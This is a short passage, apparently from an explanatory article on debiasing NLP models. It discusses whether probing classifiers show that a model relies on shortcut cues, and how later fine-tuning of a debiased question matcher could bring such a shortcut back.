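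The better scores could still reflect a real improvement. A model may have to detect a cue to discount it, and a classifier's ability to find "nobody" in a vector doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that word. UNMASK's edits are a better test of whether it does. But if a cue is still easy to read from the model's features, later fine-tuning can easily pick it up again. If a developer trains a debiased question matcher further on new customer questions in which some words again happen to go with one label, the shortcut could return quickly.
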